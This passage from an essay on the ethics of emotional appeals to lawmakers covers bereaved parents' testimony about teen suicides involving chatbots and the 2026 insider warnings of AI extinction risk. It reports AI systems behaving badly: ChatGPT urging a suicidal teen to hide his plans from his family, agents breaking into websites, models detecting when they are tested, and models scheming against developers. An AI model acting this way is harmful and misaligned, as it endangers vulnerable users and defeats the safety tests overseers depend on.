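Raine's testimony established that Adam had told ChatGPT he wanted his family to discover what he was planning and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to let them. Over six months, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It also referred him to a crisis line several times, so the system could recognise the danger and still continue the conversation. This is useful to anyone designing a safeguard, and no survey of users would have revealed it.

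The parents also described what the experience was like, which senators could not learn from a count of deaths. For the last month or so of his life, Adam avoided his father, who thought his son was angry with him. Doe said that when she looked through her son's phone for an explanation, she felt as though someone had punched her in the throat.

A story can also show that something is possible. Doe's family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, but her son got past them, so such tools can fail even when parents are attentive.

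Causes are harder to establish. Raine believes that Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently, and the chat logs make this plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Parents can be sincere and still be wrong about causes. *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science* (Dahlstrom and Ho, 2012) gives the example of parents who believe that a vaccine made their child autistic because the symptoms appeared soon after the injection. Repeated studies have found no link. Raine has much better evidence than these parents, since the logs record the content of ChatGPT's answers as well as their timing. In both cases, though, an official can learn very little about the cause from how certain the parent feels.

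The three families also could not say how common such cases are. Garcia told senators that her son's was "not a rare or isolated case", and Raine's written statement called the problem a "growing epidemic". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tests products for children, presented polling figures: three in four teenagers had used AI companions, and 37% of parents knew that their children were using AI. Both figures measure use rather than harm. The first covers only companions and the second covers AI of any kind, but Senator Katie Britt soon combined them as though they described the same activity.

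OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The number is alarming, but it is an estimate of people in distress, some of whom may have got help from the conversation.

To know whether a chatbot causes more suicides than it prevents, officials need to compare its teenage users with similar teenagers who don't use it, and no number of witnesses can supply that comparison. As an invented example, suppose 7 million teenagers use a chatbot, and 1 teenager in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Then 700 of the users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would leave conversations behind. If 900 die, the chatbot adds 200 deaths a year. If 600 die, it prevents 100 on balance, although some of those 600 families may find logs as terrible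 as Adam's, and the company would still have to answer for those conversations.

Different victims' stories can also support different remedies. California's rule on alerting parents fits Adam's story closely, because he wanted his family to notice. But a girl who is afraid of her father might stop confiding in anyone once she learned that the chatbot would tell him, and her story would count against the rule. A ban on companions for minors would not help Raine's 20-year-old.

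The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many copy age checks and bans that have not worked for social media. Nothing in this critique casts doubt on what happened to the children whose parents testified. Ambrose may be wrong about the bills, but the parents' testimony can't show that.

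### Why victims are owed a hearing

A legislature that decides what to do about a harm owes the people who suffered it a chance to describe it in their own words and to have someone with authority acknowledge it. If every senator had already read the chat logs and decided how to vote, the parents' testimony would have persuaded no one, but cancelling it would still have wronged them.

Doe said that Character.AI had forced her case into arbitration, citing a contract that her son supposedly accepted at fifteen and that capped the company's liability at $100. When she took her son to a psychologist, the psychologist more or less told her that a chatbot isn't real. Garcia said Character.AI had not let her read her son's last messages because it called them trade secrets.

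In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways people can be wronged as sources of knowledge. Prejudice can lead others to believe them less than they deserve, or their society can lack the concepts to make sense of what happened to them. Doe's experience is closer to the second, since hardly anyone in 2023 had heard of a chatbot abusing a child. By describing it in public, she made it easier for other families to explain similar experiences.

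Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that a debate that admits only dispassionate argument shuts out people whose knowledge comes from their own experience. Telling Raine to confine himself to statistics would be insulting. His grief is not a technique, so he doesn't need to justify it as one.

But senators can listen to the parents without agreeing with them. A senator could have believed all of their testimony and still voted against the GUARD Act without wronging anyone. The duty to listen also extends to people whose stories don't help the bill, such as a family whose daughter told a chatbot what she couldn't tell them and got help in time. The subcommittee had five seats for witnesses and gave none to such a family. That was a choice about how to persuade, and the duty to listen to the parents who did testify doesn't justify it.

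### Whether one victim moves people more than many

Campaigners often assume that one person's story moves people more than any statistic. Psychologists have reported that people help one known person more readily than a statistical group, and they call this the identifiable-victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in an unrelated questionnaire and then asked them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph, while others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans.

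The researchers first told half of the 121 participants that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The table shows the average gifts.

| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the effect | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Told about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |

People who learned about the bias gave more consistently only because they gave less to Rokia; they gave almost nothing extra to the statistical victims. In another of the experiments, Rokia's story raised $2.38 alone but $1.43 when statistics accompanied it. If officials behave the same way, a chair who warns members about the influence of individual stories may make them care less about Adam without making them care more about the uncounted children.

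Later research gives much less reason to expect this. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.05. This means the average person who learned about an identified victim was more willing to help than only about 54% of those who didn't. The effect was clearest when the victim was a single child in poverty who was shown in a photograph and was not to blame for her situation.

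In *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed those results and found signs that journals had mostly published studies that found the effect. They then repeated two of the 2007 experiments online with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference between identified and statistical victims. Their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money, so the original finding could still hold for real donations. But the new sample was several times larger, and the researchers had committed to their methods in advance. For now, it is safest to assume the effect is small, and absent in many settings.

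That equally weakens the advocate's claim that officials will act only if they see an individual victim and the critic's claim that the September hearing exploited a powerful psychological bias. How people respond as the number of victims grows is a related but separate question.

None of those studies involved officials. The best direct evidence comes from Schiff and Schiff, who worked with a non-partisan think tank in late 2021 to email all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control message introduced the think tank.

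Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than those who received the control message to click on a link, register for the webinar or attend it. Expert information worked about as well.

The experiment measured clicks, not votes. An increase of 30% could mean going from 10 legislators in 100 to 13, or from 1 in 100 to 1.3. Some of the stories had no victim and described competition between the United States and China. The experiment shows that a story works as well as a fact sheet for getting a busy legislator to look at the subject. It doesn't show how a legislator responds to meeting a bereaved father, which nobody could ethically test in a randomized experiment.

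### Three questions about using a story

Dahlstrom and Ho, writing for scientists, journalists and press officers, propose three questions for anyone who wants to use narrative in a debate about science policy. At the September hearing, the questions apply more to Hawley, who chose the witnesses and displayed posters of the chats, than to the parents, who were describing their own lives.

One question is whether a story is meant to help people understand an issue or to persuade them. A story meant to help people understand might show several sides or follow a character who has no stake in the outcome, while one meant to persuade follows someone whose experience supports one side. Dahlstrom and Ho note that stories persuade less well once people notice the intent to persuade, but still help them understand. They ask whether it is ethical to use a method that has to stay hidden to work.

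Hawley was open about trying to persuade. He began the hearing by saying that the companies harm children for profit and that it was time for accountability. But the companies' chairs were empty, and the hearing lacked a second side, which an independent researcher who thought the evidence was mixed could have provided.

Dahlstrom and Ho don't condemn persuasion outright. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke between "tornado politics", where everyone wants the same thing and needs to know how to get it, and "abortion politics", where people's values conflict. Persuasion is easier to defend in tornado politics. Nobody at the hearing wanted chatbots to encourage suicide, so using a story to get officials to address that fits the first category. Banning AI companions for sixteen-year-olds, or making adults prove their age to use a chatbot, raises disputes about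 freedom and privacy. The same testimony was used to support these restrictions, but it is a much better argument for stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide.

The next question is how accurate a story has to be, and in what respects. An invented story can accurately show what life would be like after a predicted rise in sea level, while a true story can mislead if it is unrepresentative. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of an unvaccinated person who catches polio, which could happen but is far from the usual outcome. They add that examples skew people's sense of what is typical even when the true rate is in front of them, so including a statistic may not correct that impression. The hearing presented three of the worst known cases, and nobody knew how common such cases were.

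Shortening testimony also makes it less accurate. Each witness had five minutes, and Raine's spoken statement left out ChatGPT's referrals to a crisis line. He had disclosed them in his written testimony, and Senator Amy Klobuchar raised them. A senator who had heard only the spoken statement might have demanded that ChatGPT send crisis messages, which it was already doing.

The last question is whether to use narrative at all. Dahlstrom and Ho worry that scientists who tell stories may lose credibility, but also that scientists who refuse will leave storytelling to people with worse evidence. They note that a follower of Kant would forbid any story that manipulates, while a utilitarian would ask whether the manipulation did more good than harm, and they don't choose between the two views. The parents had little reason to ask this question, because they had nothing to offer but their stories.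 Without those stories, the subcommittee would have heard only the two expert witnesses, and senators would have learned less about how the harm occurs.

### The incubator testimony of 1990

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl told members of the US Congress that she had volunteered at a Kuwaiti hospital. Weeping, she said that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die on the cold floor. She gave only her first name, Nayirah. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and several senators cited it before the Senate voted 52 to 47 in January 1991 to authorise war.

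A year later the journalist John MacArthur revealed in The New York Times that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm working for a group funded mostly by the Kuwaiti government, had helped prepare her appearance. Investigators later found no good evidence for the atrocity she described. She told one team, hired by Kuwait, that she had seen only one baby outside an incubator, for no more than a moment.

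The falsehood was the worst part, but even if she had seen everything she described, her listeners still wouldn't have known that she belonged to the family of an official who was asking for American troops. Tom Lantos, one of the two congressmen who chaired the session, did know. He said that hiding her name protected relatives in Kuwait. That is a reason to keep it from the newspapers, but not from colleagues who had to decide how much to trust her.

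The setting also misled people. The session looked like a congressional hearing, but the group that held it, the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, was an informal association of members. She was not under oath, so she faced no penalty for perjury. Reporters had almost no way to check what she said, because they did not have her surname and Kuwait was under occupation. The story grew as others repeated it. Amnesty International reported in December 1990 that more than 300 babies had died this way, but withdrew the claim after the war.

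Even if the account had been true, people would have relied on it to prove too much. The murder of infants would have been strong evidence of the occupiers' cruelty, and horror would have been a fitting response. But it would have been much weaker evidence that a war would succeed or save more lives than it took. The adults who arranged the testimony also had a fifteen-year-old deliver it on camera.

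Jane Doe also withheld her name when she testified to senators in 2025, but she told them at once that she was suing Character.AI, so they knew what she stood to gain. She was under oath, and the company knows who she is and can contest her account in the legal proceedings. Her pseudonym kept strangers from identifying her family. Anonymity is a problem when it hides a witness's interest from the people she is trying to persuade, as it did when Nayirah gave only her first name.

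### What testifying costs the witness

An emotional appeal can wrong the witnesses as well as the officials. "I'm sorry you have to relive those, but it's for a good cause," Senator Richard Durbin told the parents. They were adults who had chosen to come, and Raine said he hoped to spare other families. An organiser should still ask whether a recently bereaved person understands that testifying means facing hostile lawyers, strangers' comments and a permanent public record.

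The children are a harder case. Sewell and Adam had died and could not consent. Doe's son was alive and in treatment when Hawley displayed his private conversations on posters and discussed his self-harm on camera. His mother had good reasons for telling his story, and the pseudonym gave him some protection. But he will have to live with the record, and the posters were unnecessary because the senators could have read the chatbot's messages in private.

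Families usually tell their story more than once, to lawyers, reporters and legislators, and then answer written questions. The day after the hearing, Senator Hawley's office circulated the testimony in *ICYMI* (2025) under the heading "Every Parent's Worst Nightmare".

The evidence on whether speaking out helps victims heal is mixed. In *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being* (2016), Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi studied 200 villages in Sierra Leone, half of which held forums where victims of the civil war described what had happened to them. People in those villages forgave more readily and grew closer to their neighbours. They also suffered more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and these harms were still measurable almost three years later. A Senate hearing is very different, with no perpetrator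 to forgive. Still, organisers shouldn't promise grieving parents that testifying will help them, and should offer them support afterwards.

Witnesses have other interests too. Garcia, Raine and Doe were all suing AI companies, and Raine had co-founded a foundation in Adam's name. Durbin and Hawley were promoting bills that would make such lawsuits easier. These interests give the families a reason to place all the blame on the product, which officials should bear in mind. Suing doesn't discredit the families, because people with a serious grievance usually sue, and litigation often brings documents to light.

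Perhaps the most common way to misuse a family's loss is to use it to promote a different cause. At the hearing, senators promoted the Kids Online Safety Act, which was mainly about social media, and praised efforts to change Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. It is doubtful that Section 230 protected OpenAI, because ChatGPT wrote its own messages to Adam. Hawley also asked Garcia and Doe whether leaked Meta guidelines, which allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children, described what had happened to their sons, though he acknowledged that their sons had used another company's product. Unlike Torney, who had tested Meta's chatbot, the mothers could not speak about it directly.

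An official who wants to cite a family's story in support of a measure can ask whether the measure would have changed anything that happened. If it wouldn't have, the story isn't evidence for the measure, though the family may support it for other reasons. The official can also ask the family whether they support it. Klobuchar asked the witnesses what they thought of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Her question was leading, but it let Garcia and Raine say for themselves that they opposed the proposal.

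## Warnings of catastrophe

Matthew Raine could give senators his son's chat logs, but nobody can hand over the records of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### The warnings of September 2026

At the start of September 2026, Congress was doing little about AI, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and Reuters had just revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May.

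On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. His post had more than 150 million views within two days.

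Two Anthropic colleagues publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment-science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

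Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's post in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts.

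Other members doubted the warnings. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fear of extinction overstated and President Trump called it a "hoax", a word that Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected. Outside Congress, critics told Axios that the companies were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations.

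### What had come of it by December

Congress passed no AI safety law before the November elections. By 4 December it had three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, and only one had a Republican backer. Although the president had dismissed the danger as a hoax, the White House had meanwhile set up a Super Intelligence Force, which gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

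The warnings probably drew attention to proposals that already existed, at a time when real incidents had made the warnings easier to believe. Congress was quiet on 4 September and in uproar a week later, but not all of this was due to Coxon. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence before he resigned, and one of the three December bills revises a bill from July. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, they wrote that the summer's hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts".

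### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to move people to act by describing a threat. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte set out an influential model of when such messages succeed. In her model, people first judge whether the threat is serious and whether it could affect them. If they don't think so, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

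People who think they can do something about a threat try to reduce the danger, while those who think they can do nothing try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or turning against whoever raised it. On this model, a more frightening message could make people less likely to act if it doesn't offer a credible response.

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from about 27,000 people to test how well fear appeals work. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one was more favourable to its advice than about 61% of those who received a milder message or none. The effect was larger when the message described an effective response, and when it asked people to act once rather than repeatedly.

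They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the part of Witte's model that predicts they can. A smaller meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok in 2013 gives her model more support. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and the response and then measured behaviour. In these, threats worked only on people who thought they could respond effectively. Offering a response seems to help, but researchers still disagree about how much harm it does to leave one out.

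These studies concern messages to the public, mostly about health matters such as smoking, sunscreen and cancer screening. A smoker can decide tonight to quit, but a legislator who fears superintelligence has to believe that some law would make a difference and that she could get enough colleagues to vote for it. In September 2026 she had good reason to doubt that she could get the votes, because the House had four working days left before the elections. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before then.

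Johnson and Trump may have been in denial because they felt helpless, or they may have found the warnings unconvincing. Nobody can tell which from a press conference. An advocate who uses Witte's model to dismiss every sceptic will miss objections that are correct.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about extinction less. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children worked best. They think this is because people avoid reminders of their own death. That theory is weaker than they suggest, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, could not reproduce one of its standard experiments. Their message test is better evidence, though it came before the events of 2026 and its participants weren't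 officials.

They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that stories like Adam Raine's can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, but still recommend using stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". An advocate who mainly fears extinction and follows this advice is frightening officials with harms that are not her main concern. Coxon's post may have been less politically effective, but it was more candid about what worried him.

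### When it is fair to frighten people

Public health officials have argued for decades about whether they may frighten people for their own good. *Means, Ends and the Ethics of Fear-based Public Health Campaigns* (Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild, 2016) argues that this is not always wrong. Graphic advertisements can be justified, despite the distress they cause, if they prevent many early deaths from smoking. *Guilt, Fear, Stigma and Knowledge Gaps* (Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon, 2004) emphasises the harms that even a well-meant campaign can do, such as alarming people who cannot protect themselves or making sick people feel that they are to blame.

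For appeals to legislators, these arguments first require that the fear be in proportion to the danger. A health department can defend a frightening picture of a lung by pointing to death rates. No such figure exists for superintelligence, and informed estimates of the risk differ enormously. An advocate can still meet the requirement by giving her own estimate and saying that other experts put the risk much lower or higher. Hubinger gave his own estimate in a single sentence on X.

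It also matters whether the audience can act on a warning. Frightening legislators is easier to justify than frightening the general public, because legislators can change the law. Coxon mainly appealed to fellow researchers, who could refuse to take part, but most of his millions of readers were neither researchers nor legislators. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a friend, an arts reporter, who asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini had no answer, and complains that Coxon offered none. According to Curi, Coxon had mentioned a pause in AI development, but an arts reporter cannot bring that about.

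Coxon didn't need a complete solution before speaking, just as a doctor should tell a patient about a serious illness even if no treatment exists. Witte's model explains why a warning without a remedy may fail to move people to act, but such a warning can still be honest.

Following the model could even tempt advocates into dishonesty, because naming a remedy helps them whether or not they believe in it. Several members responded to the warnings by promoting a "kill switch" for AI systems. Such a switch might well stop an agent that is attacking a website, but an advocate who thinks a superintelligent system would get around it shouldn't present it to a frightened legislator as the answer to extinction. She also shouldn't let him think that he has dealt with the danger by passing whatever measure is available. In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before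 the elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Alarm can also do harm. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Frightened legislators might, for example, pass a badly drafted law that prevented stronger ones. So far, the three bills under consideration in December don't support her prediction, as they were more detailed than any before them. A less obvious harm is that officials may ignore a later warning if an earlier one turns out to be wrong, and the people hurt as a result may have had nothing to do with the earlier one.

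### Reporting a belief and reporting the evidence

Coxon's most famous sentence is about what AI developers believe, which anyone can check by asking them. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it within a day, at least for themselves and people they know. But an official who learns that AI researchers fear extinction still has to work out whether that fear is justified.

Insiders' belief in the danger is some evidence for it, since they have seen models that the public hasn't. Axios thought it would be "reckless not to take them seriously", though it admitted that outsiders could not validate such vague warnings. The insiders' belief should count for less the more likely they would be to hold it even if the danger were small. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes AI risk most seriously, so it probably attracts people who were already worried before they joined.

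Here is an example with invented numbers. An official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a given insider would be this worried if a catastrophe were coming, and a 45% chance if it weren't. One insider's warning is therefore twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so it should raise her estimate to about 2%. If she treats Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as three independent witnesses, she will double the odds three times and reach about 7.5%. But they worked at the same company and had probably heard the same arguments, so the second and third warnings should add much less than the first.

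Evidence that others can examine doesn't have this problem. Coxon gave a little of it in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), where he said that models now detect when someone is testing them. A committee could ask the companies how often this happens and how it affects their safety tests. Members could then judge how far to trust those tests, but establishing whether everyone will be dead by 2030 would take several more steps of argument, each of which could fail.

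Forlini wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News likewise objected that Coxon revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Coxon could have given any such evidence to a congressional committee in confidence. If he had none, he was describing a general trend rather than misconduct, and officials should understand his warning that way. Forlini also sees a benefit in Coxon's vagueness, because it may make it easier for other researchers to speak up without first having to prove a case.

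### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The organisation ControlAI had already tested a quieter way to warn politicians. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, usually with a colleague. About a third sat in the House of Commons, and the rest in the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the parliamentarians agreed to support the campaign publicly. They acknowledged a concern that AI could cause human extinction and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. People had told her at the start that no lawmaker would sign such a strong statement.

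She found that opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" didn't work, because the listener asked how, and she lacked the authority to convince him by herself. Instead she showed him the one-sentence 2023 statement in which leading scientists and AI executives called reducing that risk a global priority, and let him read the list of signatories. If he looked surprised, she said that she had felt the same and had asked herself why the signatories were concerned.

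She waited until then to explain how developers build AI and why they don't fully understand it. She used memorable phrases, such as "AI is grown, not built", so that politicians could repeat them to constituents. She also described an experiment in which models schemed against their developers, and compared AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. Polls and newspaper articles helped too, and politicians often asked to keep the articles.

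She started with a belief and then moved on to evidence, which seems a fair order for a 45-minute meeting with someone who mostly knows ChatGPT as a writing aid. The weak point is the list of signatories, because it doesn't show how many experts declined to sign, and a politician who sees Bill Gates on it may feel that the question is settled. She could correct this by naming a respected scientist who disagrees and explaining their reasons.

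Her account also illustrates Witte's point about helplessness. One response she heard was that Britain hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so it had no hope of controlling something as powerful as AI. She recommends replying that this is why governments must act before a technology spreads. That is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that acting would work. Her comparison with aircraft certification answers the doubt better, because regulation has clearly worked there.

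The one-in-three figure is encouraging, but it comes from the campaign itself and has no comparison group. The politicians had all accepted a meeting about AI risk, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, and some might have signed after just reading a leaflet. Fear appeals are also best at producing single, easy actions like signing a statement. García Martínez rightly discounts polite praise and looks for concrete support, but support doesn't show that a politician understood the risk or would vote for a costly bill. A short quiz some weeks later would be a better test of understanding.

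She advises her readers not to try to be the slickest advocate. If they believe that humanity faces extinction, she writes, hiding that belief helps nobody. This is a good answer to the anonymous Democrat who thought extreme predictions were discrediting. An advocate who privately fears extinction and talks only about fraud may seem more credible, but only because the official doesn't know what the advocate really thinks.

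### The charge of exaggeration

Johnson and Trump said the people warning of catastrophe were exaggerating. Nobody knows the true risk, so Johnson and Trump were partly restating their own view of it. But some of what Coxon and his colleagues said can be checked for consistency.

Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which is about four years away, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers ten years. If the risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Hubinger may well think the risk is higher or comes sooner, but an official who remembers "a 10% chance that we all die by 2030" has merged the two men's claims into one that neither made.

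Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He later told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. The two statements are compatible if racing towards superintelligence is itself irresponsible. But a reader of the post would probably have imagined worse conduct than he described in the interview.

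He also answered the charge of exaggeration by saying that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express their fear in private. If that is true, the public had been hearing an understatement and he was correcting it. Strong language also isn't exaggeration just because the outcome is unlikely, since most people would want to be told plainly about a 10% chance that their plane will crash.

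Coxon appears to have feared what he warned about, and for the reasons he gave. That satisfies the part of Keith Dowding's test that requires speakers to share the emotion they arouse. He was therefore probably not manipulating anyone, but he could still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who may have been just as sincere, and who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

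A false alarm counts much less against someone who gave a probability than against someone who was certain. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 90% chance that in 2036 people will remember Hubinger for raising a false alarm. An official who followed the anonymous Democrat's rule of distrusting anyone with extreme predictions would therefore dismiss accurate forecasters along with cranks. Officials can do better by asking for predictions about the near future, such as what Hubinger expects AI systems to do by next summer that a sceptic would not.

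### The charge of self-interest

Critics who suspect a commercial motive make two accusations that are hard to reconcile. Some told Axios that AI companies want regulation because it would favour those that already dominate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that they want to avoid it. He compares them with the cigarette companies, which delayed regulation from the 1950s by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies delay it by talking about future catastrophes, which make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small.

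Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while European lawmakers were negotiating rules on present harms, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new models, which none of the executives went on to observe. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising its voluntary rules. This fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the executives were frightened and none wanted to be the only one to stop. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan.

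Trump, arguing that the danger was a hoax, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But his question is also a reason to think the executives meant their warnings, because companies don't normally promote a product by saying it might kill their customers.

Coxon's finances help his case but don't settle it. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from its valuation. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which would rise if his post made AI look more powerful to investors and fall if it led to a pause. Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic, which could give them a reason either to exaggerate the danger or to hide it.

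What a company asks for is usually more informative than guesses about its feelings. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that safety auditors could have certified themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model in use.

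Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft after the criticism. Its staff may be sincere about extinction while its lobbyists protect the company, so an official should be more suspicious of the remedy than of the warning. A suspect motive also matters more when someone reports a belief than when they report evidence. An insider's shares are relevant if his belief is the only reason to accept a claim, but if he hands over test records, a committee can have someone else examine them.

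British parliamentarians also told García Martínez they suspected that executives had invented the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replied that the warnings also came from scientists such as Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. That answers the suspicion, though people with no financial interest can also be mistaken.

### The charge of false urgency

Johnson told CNN that lawmakers shouldn't panic, and that an emergency session on AI would make America "lose the race to China", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). A false deadline is a familiar sales trick that stops the customer from comparing prices. On the pressure account of manipulation, a false deadline can be manipulative even if everything else the salesman says is true.

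People who called for speed in September had different reasons. Coxon and his colleagues thought the danger might be only a few years away. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, instead wrote that the "policy window is open, for now" and called for "meaningful action over policy perfection", as Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. His urgency depended on how long Congress would stay interested, which isn't evidence about AI. OpenAI also favoured a Senate proposal that safety groups thought would let the industry police itself, so it stood to gain if members didn't wait for a stricter one.

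Officials can test a deadline by estimating how much harm a delay would do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% over ten years, spread evenly. A hurried law passed today would remove a fifth of that risk, or 2 percentage points over the decade. A better law would take another three months to draft but would remove a quarter of the risk from then on, or about 2.4 points, so on these invented figures Congress should wait for it.

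But that assumes both laws would pass. The hurried law would be the better choice if waiting reduced the chance of passing anything by more than about a fifth, if most of the risk fell in the next few months, or if the extra drafting didn't improve the law. So Lehane's claim about the window matters a great deal, and an official should ask him what it is based on.

Events since September only partly support him. The bills under consideration in December were stronger than those in September, so members had not lost interest, and the delay seems to have improved the proposals. But none had passed, and most of the strongest bill's measures would take another 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of AI. Anyone who thinks Congress can't spare three months for drafting should be at least as worried about the 18-month wait.

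Johnson's argument for going slowly was also a fear appeal. He described losing to China as "a threat to every single American", and his remedy was to leave the companies alone. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about China can help people inside the companies justify pushing ahead. Members could ask Johnson the same questions they asked Coxon: how likely the loss is, how much more likely a testing law would make it, and what evidence he has besides his own conviction.

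## Whether correcting for scope insensitivity justifies emotional framing

A more ambitious defence of emotional appeals starts from the claim that officials' feelings are already distorted by scope insensitivity, the tendency to value saving many people only slightly more than saving a few. If a million deaths trouble a legislator only slightly more than a hundred, an advocate who frightens him about the million may be correcting his judgment. Noggle's account of manipulation seems to permit this, since it allows an advocate to move someone's feelings towards the right level.

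The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials undervalue very large harms.
2. Emotional framing brings their concern nearer the right level.
3. They would endorse the corrected judgment.
4. They can trust the advocate to correct their concern and not overshoot.
5. So the emotional framing of very large harms is legitimate.

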